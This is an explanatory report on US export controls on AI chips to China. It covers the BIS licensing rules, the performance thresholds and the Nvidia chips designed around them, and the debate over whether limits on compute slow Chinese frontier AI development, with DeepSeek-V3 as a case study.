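# US Export Controls on AI Chips to China and the Competition to Train Frontier AI

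## How the United States controls the export of AI chips

Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to export the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and for most of that time its declared policy has been to deny those licenses. The policy is meant to limit China's access to compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, takes tens of thousands of specialized chips running for months, and American companies design the best of those chips. The theory is that if China cannot buy them, Chinese developers will struggle to train the most capable systems and the Chinese military will have to do without those systems.

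The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, and has rewritten them often. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a long-term widening of the controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". In 2025 alone, the government stopped sales of a chip Nvidia had designed for China, agreed three months later to let them resume, and then promised to allow sales of a chip with more than six times the arithmetic power.

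### What an AI chip does

A large language model is essentially a list of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, a computer runs text through the model, measures how far the model's prediction of the next word was from the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this process over trillions of words. Nearly all of the computation consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. An ordinary processor can do a modest number of these steps at a time, while an AI chip has thousands of small units that do them in parallel.

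Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip now commonly used as a yardstick, can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take one H100 about 3,200 years, or 30,000 of them 39 days. In practice, the 30,000 chips would need closer to three months, because real training runs achieve less than half of the peak rate.

Much of the loss comes from moving data. The chips in a cluster must constantly pass results to one another over links whose speed is measured in gigabytes per second. Each chip must also fetch data from its attached memory, and the speed at which it can read and write that memory is its memory bandwidth.

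Running a finished model, called inference, depends more on memory than training does. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each token. An H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can read a model with 70 billion one-byte weights at most 48 times a second. This limits a single user to 48 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Serving many users at once eases the problem because each reading of the weights can produce a token for every user, but memory remains a common limit. A chip that is poor at training can therefore be very good at inference. The distinction between training and inference has also become less clear, because developers now train models partly by having them write huge numbers of trial answers.

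### Who makes the chips

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips. Its main rival among firms that sell them openly is AMD, also an American company. Google and some other large companies design chips mainly for their own data centers. Neither Nvidia nor AMD owns a factory that could make its designs, so both use TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest contract chipmaker. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 in Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

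An AI processor needs fast memory close by. It uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make leading-edge HBM in quantity. The processor and several HBM stacks are then mounted side by side on a shared base so that data can pass between them quickly. TSMC does most of this work, called advanced packaging, too.

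The supply of top AI chips is more concentrated than that of almost any other input to AI. It depends on a handful of companies, all in the United States or in places that rely on it for their security. This is a large part of why US officials thought the controls could work.

### The law and the license

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the act authorizes BIS to keep a list of controlled items, require licenses for them and prohibit unauthorized exports. It also lets BIS issue rules without publishing a proposal for comment, which helps explain why the chip rules can change so fast. Part of the first chip rule took effect on October 7, 2022, six days before the rule appeared in the Federal Register. Some companies complained that they had no time to study it. BIS replied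 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers six months to stockpile.

The list assigns AI chips the entry number 3A090 and computers that contain them 4A090. The effect of a listing depends on both the license requirement and the license review policy, which news reports about "banned" and "allowed" chips tend to confuse. A license requirement means that an exporter must ask BIS for permission before shipping. The license review policy is the standard officials use to judge the application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is an exceptional reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts, with no presumption either way. The government can therefore open or close a trade almost completely without changing the license requirement, as it did in 2025 and 2026.

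The rules also depend on where the chips are going. Country Group D:5 is the US list of countries under an arms embargo, and it includes China. According to Morrison Foerster, China includes Hong Kong for export control purposes. BIS extended the chip rules to Macau in January 2023 through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and has treated it like a D:5 country in those rules since.

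The controls cover all of China, though the stated worry is its military. The first rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), justified this by citing "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's policy of removing the barriers between civilian and defense industry. BIS argued that the policy makes it harder to tell which goods will end up in restricted hands. It named nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, military decision-making, and surveillance of citizens as the uses it feared. By 2023, BIS was focused less on supercomputers for physics simulations and more on preventing the training of AI models. It wrote of "frontier AI" and of large general-purpose models that could improve weapons design and speed up military planning.

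Some controls apply to specific organizations rather than whole countries. The Entity List names organizations that US officials have reasonable cause to believe are involved, or may become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, can add an organization by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. The 2022 rule tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on the list. They included the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, seven national supercomputing centers, and the National University of Defense Technology. According to BIS, the university had built two supercomputers with American processors and was believed to use them for nuclear weapons work.

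A company can get around a list of names by setting up a new subsidiary in another country. The headquarters rule addresses this by requiring a license to supply controlled chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips go. Supplying a Chinese cloud company's data center in Frankfurt requires a license, just as it would in Shanghai. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the rule in November 2023 after reports that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. Later changes to the regulations left some exporters unsure whether the rule still applied to the most powerful chips, and on May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did.

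The headquarters rule applies to the supply of chips. A company that rents time on someone else's chips over a network, which the rules call remote access, receives no chips. BIS did not act against large arrangements of this kind until November 2026, with the rule it announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

### Reaching a factory in Taiwan

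The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with American technology. This matters because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. If US controls covered only goods shipped from the United States, TSMC could in principle make equally good chips for a Chinese designer and ship them straight to China.

The foreign direct product rule subjects an AI chip to US export rules, even if no American company has handled it, when three conditions are met. The chip must perform at or above the level of the 3A090 entry. It must be the direct product of specified American software or technology, or come from a plant in which a major component is such a product. Finally, someone in the transaction must know that the chip is bound for a covered country or buyer.

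In practice, the technology test is almost always met, because chip designers everywhere rely on American design software and every advanced chip factory uses American machines. Whether a chip is controlled therefore depends on its performance and destination. In 2022, the rule applied to chips going to China. A year later, BIS extended it to other countries of concern, excluding a group of close partners, and to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever they operate. The main purpose was to stop diversion, the movement of a controlled chip to a buyer or country for which it was not licensed.

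A factory may not know how fast a customer's chip will run, so BIS gave it a rough test. If a customer from a country of concern orders a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and the finished product will include HBM, the factory should presume that it needs a license unless it can establish otherwise. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. In January 2025, BIS added further checks in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

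### How the rules measure a chip

A rule about "powerful" chips needs a number. The main one is total processing performance, or TPP. In the 2023 rule BIS defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Twice the MacTOPS is therefore simply the figure in teraflops (trillions of operations per second) on the product's data sheet. For the H100, at 16 bits:

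TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

Multiplying operations per second by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the result is 15,800 for both. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts.

Nvidia also advertises 1,979 teraflops for the H100 at 16 bits, but that figure assumes that half of the weights are zeros the chip can skip. BIS uses the lower figure, for "dense" arithmetic with no skipping. It also relies on the peak performance the manufacturer claims, so TPP reflects a chip's advertised performance more than its performance in use. TPP does not account for link speed or memory bandwidth.

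The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimeters. The H100 has 814 square millimeters of this silicon, which gives a density of about 19. Only silicon made with modern, three-dimensional transistors counts toward the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older transistors.

Analysts often add up a mixed stock of chips by converting it into H100-equivalents. The unit is convenient but can mislead, because the conversion depends on which specification is compared. Nvidia's H20, which it sold in China from 2024, counts as about 0.15 of an H100 by total processing performance (TPP) but 1.2 by memory bandwidth.

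### The 2022 thresholds and the chips Nvidia built around them

In late August 2022 the government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a license to sell the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China. The October rule turned this into a general standard. It covered chips with both a processing performance of 4,800 or more, on what was essentially the TPP scale, and links to other chips that could carry 600 gigabytes per second or more. License applications faced a presumption of denial, and BIS expected to receive 1,600 more of them a year.

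The thresholds closely matched the A100, which has a TPP of about 5,000 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The link condition was sensible because a chip that exchanges data slowly with other chips is less useful in a cluster of thousands. But it let Nvidia comply easily by designing chips with slower links. Within weeks the company was offering the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes per second and its arithmetic performance unchanged. In 2023 it made the same kind of change to the H100 and called the result the H800.

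The slower links do not seem to have hindered Chinese buyers much. Each chip still computed at full speed, and engineers can arrange a training run so that less data crosses the links. BIS similarly concluded a year later that chips outside the 2022 thresholds could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

### The 2023 thresholds and the H20

The October 2023 rule dropped the link condition, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a license, including the A800 and the H800.

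With a TPP limit alone, chipmakers could have avoided the controls by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. A quarter of an H100, for example, would have a TPP of just under 4,000, which is below the limit, and a buyer could order four times as many. The performance density threshold was meant to prevent this. The rule covers any chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more, so it would cover each quarter, which would have the same density as a full H100, 19.

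Below that, a gray zone covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but under 5.92, as well as chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2 but under 5.92. Exporters could send data center chips in this zone to China after notifying BIS, which had 25 days to review each case and could object. BIS exempted most gaming chips but required notice for the fastest, those with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

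Together, these limits determine what a designer could still sell in China with no license and no notice. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 must have a density below 3.2, so it needs at least 750 square millimeters of silicon, which is close to the largest chip that current factory equipment can print in one piece. At a TPP of 2,400 or more, the density must stay below 1.6, which takes at least 1,500 square millimeters. In effect, companies could sell China a slow chip if they used much more silicon than its performance required.

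Nvidia's H20 is a chip the size of the H100 with most of its arithmetic units switched off. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 2,370, 1.3 percent under the limit, and its performance density is about 2.9.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Within 2022 thresholds? | Within 2023 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | 2.0 | No | Yes |
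| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 4.0 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 | Yes | Yes |

The table uses Nvidia's published specifications, with TPP values rounded and the A100 figures taken from the 80-gigabyte version. The H20's links run at the full 900 gigabytes per second because BIS had stopped restricting chips by link speed. The 2022 link condition expressly excluded traffic to and from a chip's working memory, and the 2023 rule set no limit on it either, so Nvidia could give the H20 faster memory than the H100. For the 70-billion-weight model described earlier, an H20 could produce up to 57 word fragments a second for a single user, compared with 48 for the H100. The H20 has about 85 percent less arithmetic capacity than the H100, which makes it much worse for training, but it matches or beats the H100 on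 nearly everything that matters for inference.

At the end of 2024, BIS restricted the supply of HBM, but not the memory Nvidia could put in a finished chip. Chinese companies that design their own AI chips need HBM as much as Nvidia does. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended BIS's controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* that the package added HBM to the control list as entry 3A090.c. A month later, the outgoing Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration declined to enforce from May 2025.

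### The reversals of 2025

Nvidia could sell the H20 without a license until April 2025, when BIS imposed a license requirement without changing the thresholds. The 2022 rule allowed the bureau to notify a company directly that it needs a license for a particular product because of the risk that the product will end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The government sent Nvidia such a notice covering the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for chips and commitments it could no longer use. AMD's chip for the Chinese market, the MI308, came under the same restriction.

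In July 2025, Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it that it would receive licenses to sell to China. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from those sales. Officials had become willing to approve licenses, but the license requirement remained and the published thresholds had not changed.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump went further and announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The announcement followed a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping and, AsiaOne reports, months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Nvidia had not reduced its performance to meet any export limit, and its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 that had triggered the license requirement since 2023.

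That requirement stayed in place for the H200, but BIS changed its review policy in a rule published on January 15, 2026. Under the rule, BIS would review applications to sell chips to China case by case if the chips had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and the exporter met a list of conditions.

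## Whether computing power decides who can train frontier models

Every threshold in the chip rules from 2022 to January 2026 rests on the premise that, if two developers differ only in compute, the one with less will have a less capable model on any given date, or will reach the same capability later. Under this premise, a developer short of chips could still eventually build what the leaders have today. How long that takes depends on how quickly developers learn to get more out of the same chips, and on whether a developer with few chips can learn this as quickly as one with many.

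### Four uses of compute

AI companies need chips for pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and serving users. A shortage affects each of these differently.

A developer with fewer chips can partly compensate by running them for longer during pretraining, the stage in which a model gains its general knowledge by learning to predict the next word. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that leading developers' training runs have also been getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027.

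In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts large numbers of problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference, so a chip like the H20 is much more useful here than in pretraining.

Before committing to a large training run, researchers compare designs and datasets in smaller experimental runs. A shortage of compute for these experiments does no visible harm at first, but it slows the search for improvements to later models. Serving users also takes compute, in proportion to how much they use the model. A company without enough chips to serve its users has to raise prices, ration access or take chips away from research.

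Training one frontier model takes only a small part of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving combined. Training xAI's Grok 4, the largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Roughly 160,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could do that in three months. A country with far less compute than the United States could therefore complete a training run of that size if it concentrated its chips on the run instead of other uses.

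### Scaling laws

A simple formula gives the compute needed for pretraining:

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (another name for the weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

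Those are the dimensions of Chinchilla, a model that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text and looked for a rule that would predict each model's loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate": give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. The average over all the tokens in a test text is the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues arrived at

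L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28.

The 1.69 is the loss from the part of the text that no model could predict. The second term is what having too few parameters adds to the loss, and the third is what training on too little text adds. For Chinchilla, the three terms are 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16, for a total of about 1.94. If compute were cut to a tenth by reducing parameters and text in equal proportion, the loss would be about 2.04.

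That increase in loss seems small for a 90 percent cut in compute because the curve is very flat, which also means that lowering the loss takes a lot more compute. With the best split between parameters and text, halving the part of the loss above 1.69 takes about 90 times as much compute. The formula also doesn't measure how much a given difference in loss matters in practice. It describes the methods of 2022, and developers have since found better ones.

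### Effective compute

Researchers account for better methods by speaking of effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

If training efficiency has tripled since a given date, a training run today produces a model as good as one that would have required three times as many operations then. This improvement is usually called algorithmic progress, although it includes gains from better training data.

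Suppose a leading developer trains a model today with 10^26 operations, and a follower can afford only 10^25. The follower never gets any more chips, but it can use each year's best methods, which cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three a year. After t years its run is worth 10^25 × 3^t of today's operations. It reaches the leader's model when 3^t = 10, so

t = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years,

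or about 25 months.

If the leader's physical compute grows fivefold each year and it uses the same methods as the follower, it will have almost 300 times the follower's effective compute by the time the follower reaches the old target. If the follower's supply also grows fivefold a year, so that it always has a tenth of the leader's, it stays about 10 months behind indefinitely. The same proportional gap in chips causes a shorter delay when the whole field is moving faster, but the field also advances more in each month of that delay.

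### How fast the two factors grow

Growth in physical compute is the easier of the two to measure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six. Epoch estimated the operations used to train each model and fitted a trend to the models that ranked among the five largest. Training costs have risen by a factor of 3.5 each year. Epoch attributes most of the growth in compute since 2010 to higher spending and less to better hardware. A bigger budget helps a developer less if it cannot buy the chips.

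Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from the compute, capability and release date of past models, because they can't observe it directly. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023 and concluded that the pretraining compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of three each year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reached the same central estimate in 2025, while a second study by Ho and colleagues that year estimated a factor of six.

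Aaron Scher took a more direct approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He picked a level of capability, found the models that had each reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a trend line. He estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year from 2023 to 2025. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, collects these estimates and adds Ho's own best guess of a factor of ten per year.

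| Estimate | Method | Efficiency gain per year | Range | Time to catch a fixed target with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Statistical model and trend lines | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) | 25 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Statistical model and trend lines | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%) | 15 months |
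| Scher (2025) | Trend lines, then judgment | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) | 9 months |
| Ho (2026) | Judgment | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | 12 months |

The last column applies the formula above to each central estimate, but the ranges matter more. A follower with a tenfold shortage of computing power waits 40 months at a rate of 2x a year and seven months at 50x. The shortage could therefore be a serious obstacle or a modest one, and the data do not show which.

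The uncertainty has several causes. Companies seldom publish their training compute, so some trends are estimated from only a handful of models. Very little data on the compute used for reinforcement learning is public. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one, can also make a follower look more efficient than it is, because researchers usually leave out the compute that went into the stronger model. A developer that relies on distillation needs someone else to build the stronger model first.

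More compute does not guarantee a better model, even within one company. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. GPT-5 nevertheless scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, compared with 138 for GPT-4.5. This is consistent with the premise behind the controls only because that premise compares developers who are otherwise equal, and the two models differed in method as well as compute.

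### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Outsiders got a rare look at the internal data in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested them on part of its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of probabilities, the typical chance a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to 47 percent. (The numbers are lower than Chinchilla's partly because code is more predictable than ordinary prose.)

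In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss data from the 13 published models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Under a formula like Chinchilla's, steady growth in effective compute should produce smaller and smaller reductions as the loss approaches its floor. Something other than steady growth must therefore explain the faster fall, unless the measurement is wrong.

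The measurement has weaknesses. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact, but Mowshowitz doubts this. The tokenizer change came with GPT-4o in 2024, too early to explain a bend in 2026. A shift toward more code in the training data could partly explain the bend, since it would lower the loss on this test more than on ordinary text.

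The acceleration's implications for the value of chips are less clear. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposes an explanation that does not require a sudden leap in research. On this account, OpenAI had trouble scaling up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated ideas at once and then used the compute it had built up in the meantime. If so, the episode supports the premise, because a company without spare chips could not have taken that last step. But Raschka observes that OpenAI did not plot the losses against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from using more compute and how much from using it more efficiently.

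Models also improved in the years before 2026, when pretraining loss was flat. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar pretraining losses, yet they score 126 and 153 on Epoch's index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly equal losses, and attributes much of o3's advantage to reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Jared Kaplan, 2026), a post that presents the equivalent curve for Anthropic, the developer of Claude, explains that pretraining loss does not reflect such gains at all.

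Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured this effect in open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Among those with the same pretraining loss, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. About half of their progress, then, did not depend on better pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up at about the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning and to let models compute for longer before answering. A developer short of chips for pretraining could still make progress in those years through such methods, but they also required compute.

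### DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024, DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, released a model called V3 along with an unusually detailed technical report. The company had trained it on 2,048 H800s, the chips with slower links that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 thresholds. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, because it sends each token to a few specialized parts of the network. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

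C ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Pretraining took 2.66 million of the run's 2.79 million chip-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. That implies about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, a third of the H800's peak for 16-bit numbers, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format with a peak twice as high. These speeds are plausible, so there is no need to suppose that DeepSeek was hiding a larger cluster for this run. Its engineers did put considerable effort into working around the H800's slow connections. They scheduled the work so that chips kept computing while data was in transit, and they limited each token to at most four machines.

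V3 was a strong model for the compute it used. By the same formula, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than 11 times as many as V3. Epoch AI scores Llama at 129 and V3, which came out five months later, at 133. The error ranges overlap, so the safer conclusion is that V3 at least matched Llama. V3 was also about level with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (134), but well behind OpenAI's o1 (143), a reasoning model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers.

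The comparison with Llama overstates DeepSeek's efficiency because Llama was not an especially efficient model. GPT-4 is a better baseline. Outside estimates put its training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, six times as many as V3's. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3, and at a threefold gain each year, methods should have become seven times as efficient in that time. V3 also scored seven points higher than GPT-4, so DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the threefold rate, the slow end of the estimates, but nowhere near the fast end. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also treats DeepSeek's models as examples of the threefold trend.

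Most of the public attention went to the $5.6 million that V3 supposedly cost. DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying the 2.79 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It covers pretraining, an extension that let the model handle longer texts, and a very short final stage of training. DeepSeek states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of the chips, which would have cost tens of millions of dollars to buy. The figure is a fair estimate of what someone who already knew exactly what to do would pay to repeat the final run. It can't be meaningfully compared with an American company's total spending on AI.

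Critics saw V3 as proof that the controls had failed. A Chinese company had come close to the frontier with a small cluster of deliberately weakened chips, and the shortage may have pushed it to become more efficient. Supporters replied that these chips, Nvidia's H800s, did arithmetic as fast as H100s and could be legally sold to China until October 2023, so they saw V3 as evidence of a flaw in the first version of the rules. They could also cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

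The supporters are right about the H800, so V3 is a poor test of whether later, stricter controls work. It is a better test of the premise that computing power decides who can train frontier models, but the result is mixed. Despite a sixfold or tenfold disadvantage in compute, DeepSeek matched models that were between a few months and two years old, which is about what the catch-up formula predicts. But its richer competitors could use the same methods on many more chips.

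In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had made from V3 by reinforcement learning, and the score rose from 133 to 140. Reinforcement learning then took little compute compared with pretraining, so having a small cluster was less of a handicap. This looked temporary, because OpenAI, Anthropic and others said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding reinforcement learning at the current pace for only a year or two before they reached the limits of their own data centers.

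### Whether efficiency itself depends on compute

The catch-up calculation assumes that a follower benefits from new methods as much as the leader does. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give reasons to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They tried to identify the inventions behind an earlier estimate that pretraining became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the important inventions from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other published work suggests that the inventions they did not test contributed less than another tenfold. Together these gains multiply to less than 100-fold, which leaves more than 99 percent of the estimated gain unexplained.

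They found much of it by training models at different scales. At 10^15 operations, a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, matched an older design that used 6.3 times as much compute. At 3 × 10^16 operations, the advantage was 26 times. If the pattern continues up to 10^23 operations, the total gain is more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from two changes, the move to transformers and the better balance between parameters and text that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

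If new methods work like this, estimates based on the largest models overstate what a smaller developer will gain. If each year's methods cut the compute the leader needs by a factor of three but cut the follower's by only a factor of two, the wait in the earlier example grows from 25 months to 40. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress."

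*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case of how much a compute shortage could reduce capability. The usual model sets capability equal to A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The paper replaces A with the smaller of A and T. A leader with A = 100 and T = 100 then has a capability of 10,000. A follower with the same algorithms but T = 10 has a capability of 10 × 10 = 100, so a tenth of the compute yields a hundredth of the capability, and better algorithms would not help. The paper also gives a reason why the effect may be weaker in practice. Researchers may have produced methods that suit large scales because their compute kept growing, and researchers with a fixed supply might look for different methods.

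The experimental evidence for all this is thin. The largest runs by Gundlach and colleagues used about 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure depends on extrapolating across five more orders of magnitude. They relied on other studies for the contribution of better data and did not consider reinforcement learning.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each year, and trained models using up to 10^19 operations. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. This is encouraging for developers short of chips, because the gains appeared in small models and anyone can download the datasets. However, Patel and Han caution that careful data selection may matter less for large models. They also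 think the main achievement of research on model design was to make very large training runs possible, which benefits the developers who can afford them.

Compute also matters for finding new methods. Ho cites Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. A laboratory that cannot run large experiments has trouble telling the good ideas from the bad. Tom Davidson offers some counterevidence in *Updates from METR report* (2026), where he estimates that AI assistance has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without running into a shortage of compute, although he thinks one could still arise later. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he adds that AI companies probably measure their efficiency gains every few months. Their compute grows little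 in that time, so most of the gains they measure would be real progress even at a fixed scale.

Davidson's evidence comes from companies with some of the largest clusters in the world, and it shows little about how research would go with a tenth of the chips. A company with fewer chips can adopt the methods that leading companies publish without repeating the failed experiments behind them, but it has to run its own experiments to find the methods they keep secret.

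## The January 2026 rule on H200 sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on January 13, 2026, effective two days later, that made it possible to supply H200s legally to Chinese AI companies. Such a supply would be very valuable to them because more compute generally helps a developer, although nobody can say precisely how much. Exporters still need a license, but BIS now reviews some applications case by case. To qualify for this review, a chip has to fall below two technical limits and the exporter has to meet nine certification requirements. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

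### Which chips qualify

The limits are a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Multiplying the manufacturers' published 16-bit speeds, in teraflops, by the bit length gives:

H200: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

MI325X: 1,307 × 16 ≈ 20,900

B200: 2,250 × 16 = 36,000

The MI325X, AMD's rival to the H200, comes within half a percent of the limit, which suggests that BIS set the limit to fit it. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200's, and exceeds the limit by about 70 percent. Its memory is also too fast, at 8,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 4,800 for the H200 and 6,000 for the MI325X.

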